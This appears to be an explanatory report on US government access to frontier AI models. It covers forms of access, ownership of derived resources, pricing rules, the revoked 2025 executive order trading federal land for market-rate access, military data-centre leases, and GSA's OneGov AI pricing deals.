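# Government access to frontier AI models and their derived resources on non-discriminatory or market-rate terms

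## What access to an AI model means and how its price can be set

Governments increasingly depend on AI models that private companies build and own. The most capable come from a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A frontier model is one that roughly matches or exceeds the best models of its time. Public agencies want frontier models for office work, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and some also want to test them for dangers. Few governments train their own, so most have to get access from a developer. The terms of that access determine what an agency may do with the model, what it pays, and what happens if the developer refuses.

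The terms of government access to AI models became openly disputed in the United States in 2025 and 2026. A January 2025 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, offered developers federal land in return for access at market rates. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for federal agencies, agreed to AI prices starting at one dollar. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over which uses a contract should permit. Much of the argument involves loosely defined words. "Access" can mean anything from sending questions to a company's servers to holding a full copy of the model, and "non-discriminatory" terms can protect the government alone or every customer.

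### Forms of access

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of access matter most to a government, and they differ in what the developer can still see, change or switch off.

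Most customers use a closed model through the developer's own servers. They type into a chat window or connect their software through an application programming interface (API), and they usually pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. This arrangement gives the developer the most control, because it can enforce its usage policy, monitor what customers do and revoke their access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses this combination as "structured access". Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI may update the service, and the customer's remedy if an update materially weakens it is to leave. The agreement also lets OpenAI change its posted prices with fourteen days' notice and suspend a customer that breaks its policies.

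In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War.

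Placing a separate copy inside a government system gives the agency much of that control. The same ruling describes in detail one such copy, Claude Gov, which national security users have had since March 2025. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy still binds the customer, but the court called that limit "purely contractual" because the company has no technical means of enforcing it. The department had argued in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The court found nothing in the government's record to explain how, and the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence on the point. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) had reported in April that the company says it has no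 "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed.

Anthropic still has some control over the supply. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. An agency with its own copy therefore has a stable model that becomes outdated, and it needs the developer's cooperation to get the next one.

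Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, so that it writes or reasons as the customer wants. This gives the customer control over the model's behaviour but does not by itself give control over its supply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that some developers let customers fine-tune through an API. The tuned model then stays on the developer's servers. The consultancy Redress Compliance advises buyers that OpenAI generally does not hand over the weights of a tuned model.

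A customer can fine-tune a model and still have no power to keep it running, as happened to the coding company Windsurf in 2025. By default, its users worked with a Claude model that Windsurf had fine-tuned. After press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the company less than a week's notice that it would cut off direct access to several Claude models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) treats the episode as proof that a developer can destroy a business that depends on it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a commercial reason for the decision, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

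Holding a model's weights gives the most control over it. The holder can run the model on its own machines, fine-tune it and keep it indefinitely, and the developer cannot monitor its use or shut it off. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. A government could also receive weights privately, under a contract that forbids passing them on. Even published weights may come with a licence, and they usually come without the training data and code, so the holder can use and adapt the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

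### Derived resources and who owns them

Derived resources are things made from or with a model. A tax office might create a fine-tuned version by training a model further on its past letters to taxpayers. An army might use a frontier model's answers to train a smaller model that can run on a laptop in the field. A hospital regulator might use a model to generate synthetic data, such as invented patient records for testing software. A benefits agency might use a model to write a software tool that sorts claims.

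Paying for access does not settle who owns any of these. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers own the output they receive but acquire no rights in the service behind it. With limited exceptions, they also may not use that output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* contain a similar ban on training competing models. The hospital regulator in the example would own its invented records but could still breach its contract by training a competing model on them. The army risks the same breach with its small model. The tax office could use its tuned version only where and for as long as the contract allowed. If the benefits agency's program calls the model each time it runs, the program stops working when access ends.

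Developers make derived resources too, such as a cheaper model trained on the output of their best one, or an internal tool built around it. A customer who has paid to use the best model has no claim to either, so a government that wants them has to name them in the contract or the law.

### Price rules

Five rules cover most of the ways to set a price. The market rate is the price that comparable private customers pay for the same service at the same time. Under price parity, the developer may not give the government a higher price or worse terms than comparable customers get. A most-favoured-customer price must be no higher than the lowest price the seller charges a specified class of customers. A cost-plus price is the developer's expenses plus a margin, regardless of what other customers pay. The developer may also give access free.

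A hypothetical case shows how much the results can differ. Suppose an agency's yearly usage would cost $1 million at list price, and serving the agency costs the developer $400,000. Smaller customers pay the list price, the largest private customer gets 30% off, and nobody gets a bigger discount. The cost-based contract allows a 10% margin.

| Rule (hypothetical case) | Agency's yearly bill | What decides it |
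|---|---|---|
| Market rate | $1,000,000 or $700,000 | Whether the agency resembles a small customer or the largest one |
| Price parity for the government | At most $1,000,000 or at most $700,000 | The same comparison, but the developer may charge less |
| Most-favoured-customer price | At most $700,000 | The largest customer belongs to the specified class |
| Cost plus 10% | $440,000 | What the developer may count as cost |
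| Free access | $0 | The developer bears the $400,000 |

Whether an agency gets the discounted price, which is $300,000 below the list price, depends entirely on which customers count as comparable to it. An agency that commits to a large volume for several years resembles the largest customer, but one that buys a few months at a time does not, even if its total spending is similar. GSA's negotiators have long had to make this judgement. Under *538.270-1 Evaluation of offers without access to transactional data*, a section of GSA's acquisition manual, they seek the seller's best price but weigh volume, contract length and warranties. They may accept a smaller discount if, for example, selling to the government costs the company more.

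The cost-based figure is uncertain because it depends on how much of the training cost the developer may charge to the agency. Training a model costs far more than answering one more question. If the $400,000 covers only running the servers, adding $300,000 for training would bring the bill to $770,000 with the margin, more than the largest private customer pays.

"Non-discriminatory" can mean either price parity for the government or equal terms for all buyers, a rule that a supplier must serve every eligible buyer on the same terms, whether or not the government is among them. Suppose the developer charges the agency and one start-up $700,000 each, but charges an otherwise identical start-up $1 million because that start-up competes with the developer's own product. The government has price parity, but the second start-up has not received equal terms. Free access for the government would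 also satisfy parity, but it might break an equal-terms rule if a private customer in the same position had to pay. Ramzanali and Rajan use "non-discriminatory" in the broader, equal-terms sense when they propose that developers treat "similarly situated" customers alike in price, speed and quality.

All the rules that refer to other customers' prices work only if such prices exist. An unreleased model has no customers and so no market rate. A model sold only to selected customers is almost as hard to price, as Anthropic's Mythos illustrates. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later extended access to government partners. According to the court, it committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". A price of zero in such a programme reflects the developer's aims and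 is little evidence of what a willing buyer would pay. Special government versions are also hard to price because no private customer buys quite the same service.

When a model has no market price, negotiators can use the price of the developer's most similar public model, or of a rival's, as a guide. That gives them a range, but they still have to guess how much the model's extra capability and scarcity are worth. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law would require developers to publish all their prices and discounts, which would help with models already on sale but could not produce a market rate for one that nobody has bought.

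### Purchase, condition and compulsion

A government can buy access to a model, make it a condition of some benefit, or compel it. A developer that refuses loses the sale in the first case and the benefit, which might be land, research money or a permit, in the second. If access is compelled, the law penalises refusal. The main American instrument for compelling access is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first. According to the District Court's ruling, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department might invoke the Act to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions.

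The way the price is set also differs. In a purchase, the two sides can bargain, and the agency can turn to a competitor. A condition usually requires the government to set a pricing rule years before it knows what the product will be. In a compelled sale, somebody has to set a fair price for an unwilling seller, so the lack of a market rate causes the most difficulty there.

A very large buyer can blur these distinctions. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. Each contract is still a purchase, but a developer that wants the department's business can no longer negotiate that provision.

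### How US agencies buy commercial products

Federal agencies ordinarily buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Part 12, which the government has rewritten in the *FAR Overhaul*, covers products and services sold commercially. Agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs, and must look first to existing government-wide contracts. The contracting officer must determine that the price is fair and reasonable, preferably by comparing competing offers. Prices are usually fixed, and Part 12 forbids contracts that reimburse a seller's costs, so the cost-based rule in the hypothetical case would rarely suit an ordinary purchase of commercial AI.

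Agencies have so far applied the rewrite through class deviations, which are approved departures from the regulation that cover a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required defence contracting officers to use the new Part 12 since February 2026. Formal rulemaking began in June with the first four of twelve planned proposals, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

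Many agencies buy through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts with pre-negotiated prices. GSA traditionally sought most-favoured-customer prices there. According to Venable's *GSA Schedule Contractors Take Note* (2025), a company disclosed which customers got its best prices, GSA negotiated a price tied to one of them or to a group, and a Price Reductions Clause passed any later discount for that customer or group on to federal buyers. Companies disliked the clause because a single discount by one salesperson could trigger millions of dollars in reductions. GSA came to see it as a barrier to new sellers, although its inspector general thought the law in effect required it.

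In April 2026, GSA made a different system mandatory for all schedule contractors (Tutino 2026, *What the Removal of the Price Reductions Clause Means*). Sellers now send GSA data on their sales under the schedule, and the Price Reductions Clause stops applying to each contractor once it switches to the new system. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, sellers no longer have to disclose their commercial pricing practices or report sales outside the schedule. GSA has tried to make up for this by gathering prices itself. Its "Pricing 2.0" model caps the government's baseline at the lowest commercial price GSA observes, excluding outliers (Smith 2026, *GSA Details Pricing 2.0 Update for Multiple Award Schedule Contracts*). In the hypothetical case, GSA would readily find the $1 million list price, but it might never learn of a confidential 30% discount.

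The default licensing rule favours the seller. Agencies take commercial software under the licence the seller customarily gives the public, to the extent that it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. They receive only the rights in that licence, and generally may not require the seller to give up more unless both sides agree. The older codified rule, *12.212 Computer software*, has almost the same wording, so the default does not depend on the rewrite. A developer's restrictions can therefore apply to government use of its model. For example, the terms Anthropic has filed under a reseller's GSA contracts include its ban on training competing models. An agency that wants broader permitted uses, or rights to derived resources, can argue that the customary terms conflict with federal law or fail to meet its needs. It must then negotiate different terms or find another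 seller.

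## The 2025 order offering federal land in return for access at market rates

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for data centres capable of developing a frontier model. In return, the companies would accept conditions that included giving the government access to the models they developed there.

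### The bargain

Each department was to look for at least three sites, hold a competition and announce the winners by 30 June 2025. A winner would lease the land and own what it built there. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

Companies had to pay fair market value for the land and bear every related cost, from environmental reviews to the eventual dismantling of the site. They also had to secure enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour, meet government security standards for model weights, and report who was investing. The main benefit for companies was speed. Permitting agencies were to give these projects priority, aiming to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department was to help find spare capacity on the grid.

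The order let payment in kind count towards the cost of a lease. A company could in principle have offered discounted access to a model in place of some of the cash rent. Access at the full market price would have earned no credit towards the lease, because the government would have paid for it separately.

### The access clause, phrase by phrase

Under Section 4(h)(vii), companies would promise "access to such models, and critical resources derivative of such models" for "national-security applications", on terms "at least no less favorable than current market rates".

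"Such models" are AI models developed on federal sites. The order has no rule for deciding where a model was developed if it was trained partly on an army base and partly in a private data centre. The commitment falls on whoever owns or operates the data centre, but a property company that rents its machines to an AI developer cannot promise access to a model that belongs to its tenant. The order expressly allowed the owner and the operator to be different companies, so a department would have had to make its lessees pass the obligation on to their tenants.

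The order does not define "national-security applications". The term plainly covers a military cyber unit hunting for intruders but not a tax office sorting letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could argue that it covers investigating an unexplained outbreak. Civilian agencies with ordinary work would have gained nothing from the clause and would have had to buy the same model like any other customer.

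The order also does not list the "critical resources". Every kind of derived resource described in the previous section could qualify, but "critical" implies that some would not, and the order assigns nobody to decide which. The phrase has no geographical limit either. If the developer used a model trained on an army base to train a smaller one in Ohio, the smaller model would still be derived from the first. On a broad reading, the commitment could cover successive generations of derived models for years.

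The access clause probably does not cover model weights. The order defines "model weight" and mentions weights in its security rules and its criteria for choosing winners, but the access clause does not mention them. A company could therefore plausibly have met its commitment through an API.

The price phrase does not name the party it protects. If it protects the government, the market rate is a maximum, and the developer may charge less. If it protects the developer, the market rate is a minimum, and the government cannot use its position as landlord to demand a lower price. The first reading fits better because the phrase appears in a list of duties that companies owe the government, and a seller has little need to commit to accepting a good price. The second reading has some support, though, because the order made companies pay market value for the land, and its drafters may have wanted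 the government to pay market value for the models.

Even if the clause caps the price at the market rate, it gives the government little more than an ordinary purchase would, because a competent buyer could expect to pay no more than comparable customers anyway. The main benefit is the developer's commitment to sell. That would matter little while several developers were competing for government business, but a great deal if one of them wanted to withhold its best model. However, a model withheld from everyone has no market rate, so the clause would have secured access to it without settling the price.

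Market "rates" are also narrower than market "terms", because a rate is a price and does not determine permitted uses. If every private customer accepts a usage policy that forbids weapons design, a developer that offers the government the same policy at the same price has offered terms no less favourable than the market's. The clause would therefore have done little to resolve a dispute over permitted uses, such as the later one between Anthropic and the Department of War.

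The qualifiers weaken the commitment further. It applies only "as appropriate", and the opening of section 4(h) requires lease terms only to the extent that they suit each department's legal authority and the national interest. A Secretary who feared that the clause would deter bidders could have softened it or left it out. The commitment must also be "consistent with any relevant Federal procurement laws". The lease would have obliged the company to offer its model, but an agency would have needed money from Congress and a separate contract to buy access. The ordinary purchasing rules, including the default in favour of the seller's licence, would still have applied.

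The clause also required access to be consistent with National Security Memorandum 25, an October 2024 directive on using AI for national security, and with its accompanying risk-management framework. A lease therefore could not have let agencies bypass the government's rules on how they use AI.

The last sentence of the clause concerns vendor lock-in, which occurs when changing suppliers would be very difficult or expensive for a customer. Companies were to develop and provide their models and derived resources in a way that prevents lock-in "to the extent feasible", using measures from M-24-18, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum. An agency that has fine-tuned a model on the developer's servers can move to a rival fairly easily if it can take its training examples and test results with it, but the tuned weights usually stay behind. The lock-in sentence would have given the agency's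 negotiators an argument for exportable data and standard interfaces, though the developer could have answered that handing over tuned weights was not feasible.

### Testing and spare computing capacity

A separate condition, section 4(h)(viii), required companies to plan how to offer computing capacity to startups and small firms on "nondiscriminatory terms". It applied only to capacity that a data centre did not need for frontier training or another purpose under the order, and it did not concern the government's use of models. Companies only had to "develop plans", and one that used all its capacity for training would have had nothing to offer.

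Section 4(h)(v) would have given the government access for testing. It required companies to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to support research and evaluations of their models' risks. This condition covers more models than the access clause does. The government could test a model that a company trained elsewhere and only ran on the federal site, but the lease would give it no right to buy that model.

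| Condition in section 4(h) | Who gets access | To what | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v) | The AI Safety Institute | Models developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site, or in work done there | A memorandum on research and evaluations, with no price |
| (vii) | The federal government, for national security | Models developed on federal sites, and critical derived resources | No less favourable than market rates |
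| (viii) | Startups and small firms | Spare computing capacity | Nondiscriminatory, under a plan the company writes |

### How a department could have enforced the commitment

An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself bind a private company. The access commitment would have bound a developer only after a department wrote it into a lease and the developer signed the lease. Until then, the department could withhold the site, and a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land.

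Once the lease was signed, refusing to provide access would have been a breach of contract, but the order sets no remedy for it. The only penalties it mentions are in section 4(i), which concerns regulations to protect computing hardware. A department would have had to rely on the lease's terms and ordinary contract law. Ending the lease of a multibillion-dollar data centre over a dispute about one agency's bill would be disproportionate, and it would close a facility the government had wanted. Damages would be hard to calculate without an agreed market rate. A workable lease would have needed smaller remedies, such as a higher rent for each month of refusal, or an arbitrator with the power to set a price.

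Enforcing market rates would also have required a right of audit, but nothing in the order lets a department inspect a developer's contracts with private customers to check what they pay. The order also sets no end date for the commitment, so a developer could train models at a military base for two years, move out and argue that the lease no longer covered its later versions.

Under Section 11(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a startup could not have used the order to sue a department that left the computing condition out of a lease.

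### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's stated reason, in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), was that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also ended the access clause, although the stated objection did not concern model access or its price.

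The new order still offers federal land. It directs the Interior and Energy departments to authorise the use of suitable sites, and the Defense Department to lease land competitively in support of its "energy, workforce, and mission needs". It contains no condition on model access, testing or spare capacity for small firms.

Executive Order 14318 also reduced what a future administration could ask for in exchange for federal land, because developers can now get much of the government's help without leasing it. The order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to help speed up permits on both federal and private land, and the Commerce Department to launch financial support for large projects wherever they are.

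### What later leases ask for

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), released the day after the revocation, named four sites, which were Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, bids for the four were due between November 2025 and January 2026. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* describes the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease" because it could anchor a partnership with the national laboratories. Applicants would pay for everything themselves. Such a partnership might include computing time or models, but the phrase is an invitation and does not set a rent.

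When the armed services lease out land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, they must get at least fair market value. The Air Force has mostly wanted money. In October 2025 it offered 3,101 acres at five bases, according to Breaking Defense. In its *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), the U.S. Air Force asks for monetary payment and first refusal on any electricity generated on site. The government may buy data-centre services from the projects but "is under no obligation to do so". When the Air Force offered about 4,700 acres in Alaska in April 2026, it again sought cash rent, according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*.

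The *Commercial Data Center RFI* for Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, in Arizona, proposed a different arrangement, a lease under which the developer would pay no cash rent and would instead provide equipment to keep the base running through a power cut. Part of the data centre might also process data for the government.

The Army has gone furthest towards taking rent in computing power. Its request for proposals at four bases allowed cash, payment in kind or both, according to Starbridge, a company that tracks government tenders. In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to its announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground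 in Utah.

In Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, an Army spokesperson said that the leases would last 50 years and that the Army would receive "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities" instead of cash. The developers could sell the rest commercially. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would use its share to run AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms.

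The Army could use its share of the computing power at Fort Bliss to run a model whose weights anyone may download, or a closed model it had licensed separately. That share would not give it any right to a closed model that a commercial tenant trained at the same site. The gap in the 2025 access clause would matter here because Carlyle and CyrusOne are landlords, and neither could promise access to a tenant's model without the tenant's agreement.

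Computing power is easier to price than an unreleased model because companies already rent it out, but it is an awkward way to pay rent over 50 years. Analysts told CoStar that payment in kind is harder to value than cash. If the fair rent for a site were $10 million a year and one AI chip rented for $2 an hour, the Army could accept five million chip-hours a year, or roughly 570 chips running day and night. If the hourly price then halved, those chip-hours would be worth only $5 million. Chips also become obsolete many times in 50 years. A fixed percentage of the data centre's capacity would protect the Army better, if the developer keeps replacing the machines.

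Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen feared a "sweetheart deal" in which developers pay well below the market price. The Army spokesperson replied in Truthout that private companies carry the financial risk while the Army gets computing capacity without spending cash. The reply does not show that these benefits are worth as much as the land, and checking that would require a published valuation of both.

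In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine sites, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which it had offered before, and this time it made electricity the priority. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reported that the leases would run for 25 years and that bids were due on 18 January 2027. The Army prefers a power plant with a data centre, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data centre alone. Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026) also says the Army wants energy resilience in return for the land.

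Across these offers, the services have asked for money, electricity and computing power. The reported terms do not include access to a developer's models.

### Other conditions on land and permits

Some of the other proposed conditions would protect national interests, like the 2025 order's requirements to secure model weights, submit models for testing and buy an appropriate share of American-made chips. A government that owns the site can write such requirements into a lease without waiting for Congress to regulate every developer. The objection is that each requirement adds cost and delay to projects whose main attraction is speed. If there are too many conditions, developers can build elsewhere, and the government then gets neither the data centre nor the safeguards.

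Other proposals would protect nearby residents. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, objected in May 2026 that the public had seen no detailed projections or enforceable commitments on the project's energy supply (Escobar 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). She asked the Army to consider moving the data centre away from homes, and to give her a classified briefing on threats to it, because the Army had not finished its own anti-terrorism assessment. She also thought the environmental review, due to end within the year, was too rushed to allow real public participation. The Army responded in Truthout that it had chosen the data centre proposals partly because their designs would avoid burdening local communities and utilities. A lease term with a penalty attached would give residents much more protection than a promise made during selection.

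The advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands wants to pause all data-centre construction on public land. Cook reported that supporters respond that the country needs the projects to keep up with China and that they help local economies. Public opinion has moved towards the critics, and in an August 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area.

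A government could also reach developers that build on private land by attaching access conditions to loans or permits. It is fairly free to set the terms of a loan, since nobody has to accept one. Permits are harder to use this way because a developer could challenge a condition as unrelated to the law behind the permit. For example, an agency that issues a permit under the Clean Water Act has authority over water, not access to AI models. Congress would probably have to authorise such a condition explicitly.

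## The General Services Administration's AI prices, from one dollar to discounted usage

While the armed services were asking for electricity and computing power in return for land, other federal agencies were buying AI models through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals made directly with technology companies. In 2025 the price was a dollar or less. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were charging agencies for usage, at 50% or 60% of the list price.

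### The 2025 offers

OpenAI's offer came first, on 6 August 2025. Each participating agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*. The offer also included 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* gives the earlier contract price as $191 per user per year.

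GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) lists Anthropic's price as $1 per user, though reports differ on whether it was per user or per agency. The headline of GSA's announcement (2025) offered Claude to all three branches of government "for Just $1" without giving a unit, and many readers assumed that the terms matched OpenAI's $1 per agency. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid Anthropic $10,000 and OpenAI $1. Both sums are trivial, but only Anthropic's total rises as more staff sign up. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government.

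All three offers were for federal bodies only. Anthropic's covered the executive, legislative and judicial branches, but the purchase guide from Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, mentions only civilian executive-branch departments.

The end dates moved several times. Anthropic's price was due to lapse on 10 August 2026, then on 30 September, and finally on 31 October. GSA listed Google's package as ending on 31 December 2026, later brought the date forward to 30 September, and has since extended it twice. The table shows where the offers stood in late November 2026, according to GSA's *Buy SI*, the agency's price list. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new name for AI.)

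| Developer | Introductory price | When that price ends | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Ended 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | Ended 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | Not announced |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Not announced |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Not announced |

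None of the introductory prices is a market rate in the sense used earlier, because no comparable private customer could get them. They are much closer to free access.

### What replaced them in 2026

OpenAI and GSA announced a new agreement on 10 September 2026, which runs for 27 months from 1 October. The deal waives the usual licence fee, which OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) gives as $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. Agencies do not have to commit to a minimum spend. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, so the deal is open to a public workforce of about 23 million people.

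OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage", and each agency has to place and fund its own order. GSA lists cloud marketplaces among the ways to order, so an agency that reaches OpenAI's models through another company's cloud should check that its usage qualifies. OpenAI prices two of its cybersecurity services differently. Governments get Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, at half the standard commercial price but pay the full commercial price for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced work such as testing whether attackers could exploit a flaw.

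Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). State, local, territorial and tribal governments can use this deal too. Wilkinson notes that private companies have also moved quickly from paying per user to paying for usage.

Google's offer was due to end on 15 November, but Google and GSA extended it at the same price until 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Gemini could cost much more after that. Carahsoft's page for the offer, which FedScoop quoted, states that customers "must renew at a per user price" when the promotion ends.

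The government's own platform, USAi, has also stopped being free. GSA launched it in August 2025 so that agencies could experiment with several developers' models in one place at no cost. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that since the start of September 2026, agencies have had to pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". GSA passes on the cost of the tokens and adds a charge of its own. This resembles cost-plus pricing, except that GSA rather than the developer collects the extra charge. GSA's price list does not include the amount of the fee.

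Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued in October that agencies that pay the fee for USAi avoid months of security approvals and trials (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Palmer also said that GSA still aims to pass on the OneGov savings. GSA has not published the fee, so an agency cannot tell from the price list whether USAi is cheaper than buying directly.

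### A worked example with 10,000 users

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 ChatGPT users, whose usage would cost $3 million a year at list price. The list price of their licences, at $15 a month each, is $1.8 million a year. The second column of figures shows the same agency with ten times the usage.

| Yearly cost (hypothetical agency) | Usage lists at $3 million | Usage lists at $30 million |
|---|---|---|
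| Licences at list price | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Licences and usage at list price | $4.8 million | $31.8 million |
| Bill under the 2025 OpenAI offer | $1 | $1, if the plan allowed that much use |
| Bill under the 2026 OpenAI deal | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Saving against list price in 2026 | $3.3 million (69%) | $16.8 million (53%) |

Under the 2025 offer, OpenAI bore the financial risk of heavy use and could limit it by restricting its most advanced models after the first 60 days. Under the 2026 deal, the agency bears that risk. It pays half the list price for each token, but the discount doesn't limit how many tokens its staff use, so ten times the usage costs ten times as much.

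A small share of the workforce could cause this growth. An AI agent that spends an hour working through case files can consume far more tokens than a person typing questions. If 500 of the 10,000 users started running such agents, at a list price of $54,000 each per year, they would account for the entire rise from $3 million to $30 million. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in August that "a small group of power users" can drive a disproportionate share of costs. According to Wilkinson, the research firm Gartner also says that vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, which makes spending hard to forecast.

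OpenAI's May 2025 terms also let the company change its list prices with fourteen days' notice. If OpenAI raised them by 20%, the agency in the first column would still receive its 50% discount, but its bill would rise from $1.5 million to $1.8 million. GSA calls the arrangement "stable, discounted pricing", but only the percentage discount is stable. If list prices fell, the agency's bill would fall in the same proportion.

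An agency's usage determines whether the new deal is better than what it had before the $1 offer. At the old price of $191 per user, 10,000 users cost $1.91 million a year. The 2026 deal is cheaper if their usage would cost less than $3.82 million at list prices, or $382 per person. At ten times the original usage, the agency pays $1,500 per person, almost eight times the old price, though it also gets far more work out of the models.

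An agency that wants a cap has to set one itself. GSA's buying guidance recommends usage limits and regular reviews of consumption, and OpenAI promises spending controls. Federal agencies have a strong reason to use them because the law forbids officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. But an office that reaches its cap in July must find more money, switch to a cheaper model or do without until the new fiscal year begins in October.

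### Arguments over near-free access

Supporters of the 2025 offers can point first to speed. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. At $1, an agency does not need a new appropriation or a reliable forecast of demand. By September 2026, more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT through OpenAI's existing agreements, though that figure does not measure how many of them use it.

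Some evidence suggests that the tools are useful. OpenAI reports that state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced most initial literature reviews in under 30 minutes, down from days or months. OpenAI sells the tools and chose these examples, so they probably show the product at its best. They also don't establish whether the price had to be $1, since a useful tool could justify an ordinary price.

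Cheap approved tools may also keep staff from using unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An approved chatbot is a safer alternative, but staff could go back to unapproved tools if they lose access to it after a year.

GSA's savings claim is weakly supported. The agency puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, roughly twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post, notes that GSA does not explain how it calculated the figures.

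The method matters because a discount saves money only on things the buyer would otherwise have bought. Suppose an agency gave ChatGPT to 10,000 people for $1. Compared with paying $191 each, it saved $1.91 million. But if it would have bought only 2,000 licences at that price, its spending fell by $382,000. The other 8,000 licences have some value, but they saved it no money. Usage discounts make the problem worse. In the worked example, the calculated saving grows from $3.3 million to $16.8 million when the agency's bill rises by $13.5 million.

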